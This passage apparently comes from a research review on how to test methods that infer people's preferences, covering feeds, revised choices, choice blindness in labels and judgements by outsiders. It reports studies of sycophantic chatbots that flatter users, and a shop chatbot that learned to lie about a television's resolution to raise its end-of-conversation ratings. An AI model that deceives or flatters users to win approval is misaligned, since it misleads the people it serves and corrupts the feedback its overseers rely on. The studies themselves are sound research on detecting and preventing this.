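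The weak link between priorities and ratings fits better with a mismatch between the text features and the qualities people had in mind than with people not knowing what they reward. If not knowing were the whole explanation, priorities should not have predicted ratings on any measure, but they did on at least one. People's reasons for choosing an answer also support the mismatch explanation, because they closely matched how people had rated that answer's qualities but were only weakly related to the text features.

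Another possibility is that the last measure captures overall quality, because models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others. Chen and colleagues removed this shared component and still found a link of 0.29. When they paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the average link was −0.06, compared with 0.93 in the same kind of test when the qualities matched. So people's priorities seem to be about particular qualities.

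The last measure may also do better simply because averaging many people's perceptions makes it less noisy. It was significantly better than the text features, but the feature combinations in between did not differ significantly from either after correction for multiple comparisons. People's priorities may also depend on the request. For instance, they rewarded length more in conversations about controversial topics, and a single importance rating cannot capture that variation.

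A pooled model put 65.8% of held-out pairs of answers in the order people preferred, and no method the researchers tried for adding people's stated priorities detectably improved its predictions. Written comments were the most useful personal information, adding 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model added 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate each person's weight on length. Comparing stated priorities with individual weights estimated from so little data would show at best a weak match, even if people knew their own priorities perfectly. A study that brought PRISM participants back two years later also found little gain from personalisation.

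### Stated wishes and social media feeds

A social media feed lets researchers compare self-reports with a ranking that people actually use. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter, now X, ranked posts mainly by how likely it predicted users were to engage with them, such as by replying or sharing. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each one. Users could answer yes, no or indifferent.

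Overall, users wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the ranking did well when judged by behaviour but not when judged by what users said about political tweets. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues (2023) report that 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

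Following an account is also a choice, and it seems to fit people's stated values better than the ranking does. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that the ranking favoured. In a replication, the correlation with the ranking's values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

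The posts that people liked or shared generally reflected their stated values, but those they replied to often did not, especially among Democrats. People can reply to argue with a post, yet X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This could explain why the ranking departs from users' values, but Epstein and colleagues did not test this causally, and their labelled engagement data came from only 149 people. The difference between replies and other engagement still suggests that testers should not combine every kind of engagement into a single measure of revealed preference.

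Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, examined how young adults explain the gap between the content they say they want and the content they engage with. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged significantly more with such posts while scrolling. The final sample included only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four others who showed no gap, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

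In interviews, the participants chose one of three fictional users and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants preferred their own version. Two participants deliberately imitated a company trying to keep people on its site. Two others wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A feed built from someone's stated values may therefore fail to reflect them if she can't recognise the content she says she wants.

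### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection to self-reports is that people may say what makes them look good, which is known as social desirability bias. Someone who enjoys political insults might not admit it in a survey. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by asking participants to design a feed for a fictional person instead of judging their own habits. But people may think a stranger should read different things from what they want to read themselves, so the answers are partly judgements about someone else. Testers can instead compare self-reports with behaviour more deliberate than a click, such as following an account. Users' stated values agree with the accounts they follow, which suggests that their answers are not only for show, although people may also follow some accounts to make an impression. Even an honest answer can be unstable, because people sometimes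 approve of something less when they reconsider it.

Critics also say that survey questions are too abstract. Almost everyone wants accurate answers, but knowing this doesn't help a developer decide how long an answer should be. The PRISM results support this criticism, but they also suggest that asking directly about length and other concrete features would help. Platforms can go further and ask about individual posts, as the Twitter study did. But users can't answer questions about every post they see, so the platform has to predict most of their answers from a few. These predictions are themselves inferred preferences, so they have to be tested against answers that weren't used to make them.

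Another concern is that people may ask for an echo chamber. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But most of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side. The top ten showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other. Participants in the news study, by contrast, built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, but they were choosing for someone else, from posts the researchers had selected to cover both sides.

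Milli and colleagues reply that twenty tweets may have been too few to include much civil content from political opponents. Many tweets had tied scores because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the first version ordered those tweets at random. When the researchers instead put the less hostile ones first, this greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing users more posts from their own. The new order fit users' answers just as well, but it relied on the researchers' judgement that less hostility is better.

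A self-report can be accurate even when the user wants an echo chamber. If she sincerely wants to hear only from her own side, a method that infers this has inferred her preference correctly. Whether a platform should act on that preference is a separate question, which we can't settle by asking her what she wants.

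## Testing against what people endorse after reflection

Anyone who tests a method against reflective endorsement treats what users want after reflection as better evidence than what they first asked for. For example, a user who asks for posts from her own political side might withdraw the request once she sees what her feed leaves out. As with self-report, the user still makes the judgment, but she makes it with more time, information or experience.

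Testers can find out what people endorse by letting them revise their choices, asking them to approve a general rule, or asking them later whether they regret what they did. Some also ask users to approve a model's summary of their tastes. Testers who use these methods assume that people's judgments after reflection deserve more weight than their initial choices.

### What a fully informed person would want

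Philosophers defended that assumption before economists ran experiments on it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A smoker's craving is irrational in this sense if it would fade once she properly pictured the illness smoking may cause.

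In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a version based on advice. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. The advice matters because full information changes people's desires in unhelpful ways. A fully informed Nora would know how every film ends and might not want to watch any of them, but she could still tell the actual Nora which ones to see.

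David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could hold all this information at once. Much of it is about what different lives feel like, and some of those experiences are incompatible. A person can't know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, unaware of any alternative, while keeping the alternatives in mind. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that absorbing so much information would also change someone's personality and concerns. The actual person could then reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should determine what is good for her.

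No experiment comes near full information, so researchers need a weaker premise. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, assume that preferences formed closer to the ideal conditions are a better guide to what matters for a person's welfare. They accept that this could be false. For example, a patient who learns about a drug's side effects but not its benefits knows more than before but may choose worse. Rosati's worry also applies on a small scale, because explaining decision theory to participants at length may lead them to answer as decision theorists would.

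### Choosing rules, breaking them and revising

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, provides the best-known example of someone revising a choice after reflection. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Then he imagined each choice as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In both choices, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter. On those 11, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. Savage had taken the certain money in the first choice, so he reversed his second preference and concluded that he had corrected an error.

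Savage was applying a rule called independence, under which mixing the same lottery into both options should not change which one a person prefers. Economists call such rules axioms. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people also regard breaking them as an error. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, worked through three stages.

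In the first stage, participants decided whether to let a rule make a later choice for them or to make it themselves. A diagram explained each rule using coloured circles, each of which stood for an unspecified lottery with prizes of up to $30. Participants had to wait at least 30 seconds before deciding on a rule. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so accepting a rule meant giving up control over real money.

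Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, to check whether they were accepting rules just to save effort or please the researchers. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C is given C when the choice is between A and C. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

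In the second stage, participants chose between lotteries in 33 problems taken from earlier experiments where people often broke the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made, with a neutral explanation that the rule implied different choices. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither. In the 468 conflicts with standard rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and did neither 37% of the time. In the 124 conflicts with opposite rules, they changed their choices 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

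| Rule | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |
| Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 83% | 11% | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
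| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 83% | 14% | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Branch independence: replacing one shared part of both options with another changes nothing | 82% | 15% | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Consistency: whoever picks A over B once always does | 85% | 5% | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |

The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on the dominance rule, which produced 194 of the 468 conflicts. Participants accepted this rule more often than any other but rarely changed their choices to fit it. If all six rules were weighted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

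Participants who left a conflict unresolved may have stood by both the rule and the choice, or they may have been tired. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last. A tester who counts every unrevised choice as endorsed will therefore include some that participants were too tired to revise.

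Revisions can also change a method's score. The logistic choice model gives each option one utility, so the choices it rates as most likely always satisfy transitivity. Suppose such a model correctly predicts 70 of 100 choices, and the other 30 break a rule that its predictions follow. If people revise 14 of those 30 to agree with the model, its accuracy rises to 84% without any change to the model. This gain is fair if people regard their original choices as mistakes, but if the procedure pushed them towards the rule, the test favours methods that assume it.

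### Which violations people regard as mistakes

Older evidence suggests that Savage's reaction was unusual. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices like his, followed by written arguments for and against independence. Few changed their answers. Steven Humphrey and a co-author recently repeated the experiment with real payments and many more people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the repeat confirmed that people systematically violated independence after reading the arguments, but not before.

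Differences in study design could explain the disagreement. Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument for each side. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a plausible general rule and then where they had broken it, but no argument defending those choices. Benjamin and colleagues objected that the rule itself acts as an argument, so the results may overstate how much people value it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own follow-up, which tested only independence, online with 500 people, supports the older finding on that rule. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rule, they changed them to fit that rule equally often. Participants who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the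 rule 17% of the time, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but if revisions came from careful thought, one might have expected the better reasoners to side with the rule more often.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated all conflicts as independent, although some participants contributed many and others none. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations that each person corrected for each rule. Across all rules, people still corrected more violations of standard rules than of their opposites. But in separate tests of each rule, the difference was significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

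They conclude that the data do not support calling violations of the other four rules mistakes. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that people stand by those violations. Participants changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency, the highest rate for any rule, and the comparison fails mainly because so few of them had accepted the opposite rule. The case is stronger for independence, where the online study had hundreds of conflicts and still found no difference.

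Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online. Of these, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, significantly more than the 7% for the opposite rule but less than the 71% for the same rule in the original laboratory. Although this was one of the two best-supported rules, participants in the larger sample did not correct most of their violations when given the chance to reconsider.

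Some people may break a rule on purpose. Herweg and colleagues give the example of two lotteries that depend on the same random number from 1 to 100. The first pays €30 on 20 numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The second pays €30 on 20 numbers, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42, so choosing it breaks the dominance rule. But the first pays nothing on all 20 numbers where the second pays €30, so someone who would hate to miss the €30 might knowingly take the second.

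To find such cases, Herweg and colleagues let participants revisit every choice, including those that broke no rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. The researchers had designed the lottery display to help participants see what they might miss, so the share could well be lower elsewhere. Still, a tester who automatically "cleans" choices that break a rule would delete some considered preferences.

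### Reconsidered risk aversion

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same decision in different ways, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed them together, asked whether it made sense to answer differently, and let the student change either answer, both or neither.

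About half of these invitations to revise concerned answers that already agreed. These served as a placebo, because someone who changes answers just to comply should change these too. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the revision rate was 46.0% for conflicting answers and 1.9% for matching ones. Over the two sessions, conflicts between differently worded versions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Revision did not reduce violations of one rule, that a choice should not depend on outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

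The placebo can't rule out that students felt pressure to make mismatched answers match, and revising a hypothetical investment has no financial consequences. But the direction of the changes is informative. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that reconsideration cut the variance of people's response errors by 70%. They found no systematic change in average risk aversion, though their estimates of that average were noisy.

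If the pattern holds more widely, a method fitted to first choices could correctly infer which option people prefer but underestimate how firmly they prefer it. In the logistic model, cutting the error variance by 70% has the same effect as multiplying every utility gap by 1/√0.3, or about 1.8. Nora's gap of 0.8 between the thriller and the documentary would become about 1.5, and her chance of choosing the thriller would rise from 69% to 81%. On her reconsidered choices, a method that still predicted 69% would be as accurate as one that predicted 81%, but its log loss would be worse.

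### Three diagnoses of the same choices

Asking people to reconsider everything is slow, so economists have looked for quicker ways to identify choices that are poor evidence of what someone values. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The paper calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. It avoids the word "mistake" because a shortcut that saves effort can be sensible and still leave room for improvement.

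The most established method is to check whether people understood the facts of the decision. Another is to ask how confident they are that they chose well. A third, pattern matching, uses a similar task that has a correct answer. For example, a researcher might replace a 50% chance of $20 with a guaranteed payment of half of $20. Anyone who takes $8 instead loses $2 for no benefit. If people undervalue the guaranteed payment as they do the gamble, their apparent caution about gambling may come from trouble working out what the options are worth.

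Bernheim and colleagues applied the methods to two well-known patterns, risk aversion over small amounts of money and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four.

Checks of understanding gave no reason to treat either pattern as an error. Pattern matching implied that people who showed the patterns were choosing badly, while low confidence implied that people who did not show them were. An economist who excluded suspect choices before estimating risk preferences would therefore keep the cautious choices under one method and discard them under another.

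The researchers then looked for the source of the conflict. People often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether a gamble would pay off or because they liked the options almost equally, and neither is a sign of a bad decision. Pattern matching failed because many participants thought the guaranteed payments involved risk. Among people who understood the tasks, the patterns remained strong for real gambles but became much weaker for guaranteed payments. This suggests that much of their caution was a real preference.

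Checks of understanding work best, but they missed a substantial share of the clear errors in the tasks with correct answers. A failed check is a good reason to drop a choice from a test set, but the choice may still be unsound if the person passes. Dropping low-confidence choices is harder to defend because many of them are close calls, which are hard for any method to predict. Removing them would raise the method's accuracy without making the remaining choices a better guide to what people value.

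### Approving a choice one did not make

A test of endorsement only works if people would object to a choice they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

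In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. Fifty online participants read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer labeled as the participant's choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

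The page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some of their explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. Participants who did not object may therefore still have noticed a problem, and failing to object or to notice does not prove that they had no preference when they chose.

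The result is still a serious problem for anyone who measures endorsement by asking people to confirm something. If people let 91% of wrong answers pass, a method whose inferences they accept 91% of the time in a similar format may have inferred nothing about them. Testers can guard against this, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, by mixing in items that people should reject and reporting the difference in approval. Displaying the alternatives together also helps. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped choice went on to choose in line with it, so testers should collect any held-out choices before they ask for endorsement.

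The swaps happened after participants had chosen, so they did not alter any labels. To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu separately reversed a random share of the preferences in an existing dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels reversed. But the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster. It halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters.

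The logistic model explains why accuracy and margin come apart. If people prefer answer A with probability 0.69 and someone reverses a random share e of the labels, the data will show A winning with probability

0.69(1 − e) + 0.31e.

That is 0.65 when e is 10% and 0.58 when it is 30%. Answer A stays ahead in both cases, so a model with enough data would still rank the pair correctly. But the inferred utility gap falls from 0.80 to 0.63 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, and it disappears only when half the labels are wrong.

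Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on the unaltered labels as the judge. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the faulty model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This failure would be easy to catch because the model's accuracy is at chance, but lower error rates are harder to spot. Wu could statistically detect a reversal rate as low as 10%, but only by training several models or comparing them with one known to be clean, which developers usually can't do.

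If annotators make most of their errors on close pairs, the damage could also be greater than the random experiment suggests. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly vanished, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

### Approval now and judgement later

Chatbot users often rate an answer seconds after reading it, before they have acted on it. Flattery is a good test of whether such ratings match later judgements. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those whose actions were affirmed rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher. On a seven-point scale, they also rated themselves about one point more in the right and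 were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read invented disputes, and the effects on their judgement were larger.

Whether these people were worse off depends on who was right in the dispute. A large online community had already judged the user to be at fault in the invented disputes, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones. Participants answered all the questions straight after the conversation, so the experiments show that people approve of flattery and that it changes their judgement, but not that they would disapprove of it later.

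A longer study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering AI system, while others used a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Users of the flattering system reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ detectably in emotional well-being or time spent with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three systems, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say their preferred system gave the most useful advice.

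The harm was small, and the researchers measured it in different people from those who stated a preference between the systems. The more worrying result for a tester is that users of the flattering system kept rating their conversations as more helpful throughout the three weeks, so waiting did not lead them to regret their approval. A person has little reason to blame a chatbot when dinner with friends is slightly less enjoyable than it used to be, and only a comparison between groups can reveal the connection.

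Immediate approval can also favour flattery without any measurable harm to the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one AI system. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, and the most flattering version 8.7%. People who discussed policy questions with the accurate version rated it significantly lower for respect and satisfaction, but they changed their opinions about as often as users of the other versions. In a second study, people who used the accurate version to improve their emails wrote no better ones. The tasks were short. The accurate version may also have had a colder tone, so some of the lower ratings could reflect a sincere preference about tone.

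Records of ordinary use contain a few cases of actual regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers could see regret only when users returned to express it, so the records can't show how common it is.

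Developers can respond by changing when people make their judgements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop, where a chatbot knew the details of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75.

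When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for instance, to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution when none did, so the customer left satisfied but with the wrong television. In the alternative, which they call hindsight simulation, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater saw the result before judging the conversation. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together. Another language model played both customer and rater in training, but in an online study, human participants also did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight and liked it more.

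The method works because a chatbot can raise its rating at the end of a conversation by inflating the customer's expectations, but it can't inflate an outcome simulated independently of what it said. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because its errors don't reward the chatbot for lying.

Hindsight is most useful when the outcome settles a factual question, such as whether a television has the right resolution. It is less reliable when luck affects the outcome, since a customer who follows good advice but gets a faulty set may give the advice a low rating. A tester can reduce this problem by showing the rater what happened to many customers instead of one. It is harder to know what to do when the outcome changes the person. A student who takes a demanding course on a chatbot's recommendation may resent the advice during the exams and be grateful for it ten years later, after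 the course has shaped what she cares about.

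## Testing against the judgement of other people

A tester who can't wait ten years to learn whether the student was glad she took her course could ask her tutor instead. The tutor might say what her decision to enrol suggests about her, whether she would choose the course again, or whether it is a good course. Researchers test preference learning methods against all three kinds of judgement, and often call them all "human judgement".

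| Question for the outsider | Role of the answer | What it means if a method matches it |
|---|---|---|
| What does this choice suggest she likes? | Something to explain | The method reasons about people as observers do |
| Which option would she pick? | Stand-in for her own answer | The method agrees with someone who may be wrong about her |
| Which option is better? | Verdict on the options | The method applies the outsider's standard |

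### How observers read a choice

Jern and colleagues had 85 students rank 47 choices made by hypothetical people, in two versions of the experiment. For 43 students, each card showed a choice between bags of candy, and they judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked an item X. The other 42 saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate X. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, accurately described a similar task as a benchmark for theories of how people infer preferences.

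The model has to combine how likely the choice would be if the chooser liked X best with how likely it would be whatever she liked. Suppose each item has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so an observer initially expects X to have a utility of 1.40. That expectation rises to 1.51 if the observer sees someone take X over A, and to 1.56 if she takes X over both A and B. An observer who used only the first probability would rank these two choices in the opposite order, because even someone who likes X best picks it less often from three options (42%) than from two (59%). Using only the second would make every surprising choice seem informative, including a choice between two bags that both contain X.

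The table shows how closely each version matched the students' average ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version of the model | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities, ranked by expected utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Both probabilities, ranked by the chance that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Only how likely the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Only how surprising the choice is | 0.74 | 0.59 |

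On average, an individual student's rankings correlated with the group's at 0.90 for candy and 0.76 for shocks, so the full model came closer to the group than a typical student did. But there were no real choosers to check against, and the model's correlation with the group would be just as high if the students and the model shared a mistaken assumption about how people choose.

A test like this can penalise a correct answer, as happened in one of the model's few clear misses. Five cards showed only one option, and eight showed choices in which every option contained X. Neither kind gives any evidence of whether the chooser likes X, and the version of the model based on expected utility correctly ranked them all equally. The students ranked the single-option cards lower, which counts against the model as a description of the students. Testing whether the model can identify tastes would require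 real people to choose between real bags of candy and then choose again from new ones.

### Observers as a standard for an algorithm

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used observers' judgements to support an algorithm meant to learn what people value. The algorithm allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the paper's example, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its immediate value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23, but she will change her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

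The algorithm applies this to people walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop and reaches the cafe. From paths like these, the algorithm estimates the walker's utilities, beliefs and discounting together.

In the main test of preference, 50 people saw a walker end up at the donut shop twice and take the long route to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants judged that the walker did. A model that didn't allow for the walker changing their mind would infer a preference for donuts.

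The 59% is a degree of belief and the 54% is a share of people, so the two numbers are less alike than they look. If every participant had been 59% sure of the cafe and had named the more likely option, all 50 would have named it. With 50 people, 54% is a split of 27 to 23, which is compatible with an even split. The result does count against the idea that observers simply assume a person prefers whatever she chooses most often, because then hardly anyone would have named the cafe.

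The participants' explanations are better evidence for the algorithm. In one experiment, 31 people explained a path like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, and the three most plausible were the same for the algorithm and the participants. False beliefs and plain preferences carried more weight than temptation in both cases. Another 120 people first saw the walker favour the cafe on two earlier trips, and their most popular explanation was temptation or its avoidance.

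A match like this shows that the algorithm allows for temptation and ignorance as ordinary people would, but not that it does so correctly. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations, which is plausible for choices about lunch. Observers' explanations can also reveal the shared assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, a method can't learn from behaviour alone. Still, Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human inferences as the standard for such algorithms.

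### Guessing what a stranger will like

When an outsider guesses what a person prefers, the person's own answer is the right one, so researchers can measure how often the guess is correct. In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked 16 people to rate 15 films they had seen and write a sentence about each. Six recommendation algorithms, one of them random, then suggested more films, which the users also rated. Nineteen assessors read users' first ratings and comments and guessed how they had rated the suggested films. The final data covered 284 user-film pairs and 870 guesses.

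The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last column is the agreement expected from random guesses with the same mix of high and low ratings as the assessors' guesses.

| Measure | Assessor and user | Two assessors | Random guesses and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating out of five | 32.9% | 37.6% | about 25% |
| Both on the same side, like or dislike | 62.1% | 67.8% | about 50% |

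Assessors did only slightly better than random guessing, and they agreed with one another more often than with the user. Using the majority view of three assessors raised the like-or-dislike figure to only 64.4%. Assessors tended to overrate films the user disliked.

Lu and colleagues describe these results as encouraging, partly because the assessors' guesses worked much better for ranking recommendation algorithms. They ranked the algorithms by the users' own ratings and again by the assessors' guesses. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the measure of quality. Rankings based on films the user had already rated, which is how developers usually test such systems, had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the rankings based on the users' own ratings.

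Weak guesses can rank systems well because errors shrink a difference without reversing it. Suppose that assessors are right 62% of the time whether or not the user likes the film. If users like a share p of a system's suggestions, assessors will report a share of

0.62p + 0.38(1 − p) = 0.38 + 0.24p.

A system whose suggestions users like 70% of the time will appear to score 55%, and one at 50% will still appear to score 50%. The better system still ranks higher, but by 5 points instead of 20. The ranking becomes unreliable if the errors favour one system, for instance one that suggests famous films which assessors expect everybody to enjoy. The study had only six algorithms to rank, including the random one, which should be easy to place.

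Methods that predict an individual's taste are harder to test against other people's judgement. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Krishnan and others in which a recommendation algorithm predicted users' film ratings better than people who had seen the same users' past ratings. If other people predict less accurately than the method, scoring it against their judgements will count some of its correct predictions as wrong.

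### Annotators who play a user

AI researchers often ask annotators to judge answers on behalf of someone they have never met. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators guessed which of two answers a famous person would prefer. Their instructions were to assume that people like answers supporting their own views, and not to consider whether the person might want to hear the other side. Some annotators lacked the background knowledge, and many felt lost comparing long texts. A language model that matched these annotators might only have been following the same instructions.

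Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied the effect of rewriting test questions to suit a particular user. They described four types of programmer, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as each type might phrase them. Other language models then judged the answers from that user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons against a smaller model on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones.

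Six graduate students made 12 comparisons each to check the judges, playing either the beginner or the advanced developer. The comparisons came from a pool of 32, only eight of which used rewritten problems.

| Agreement on which answer is better | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
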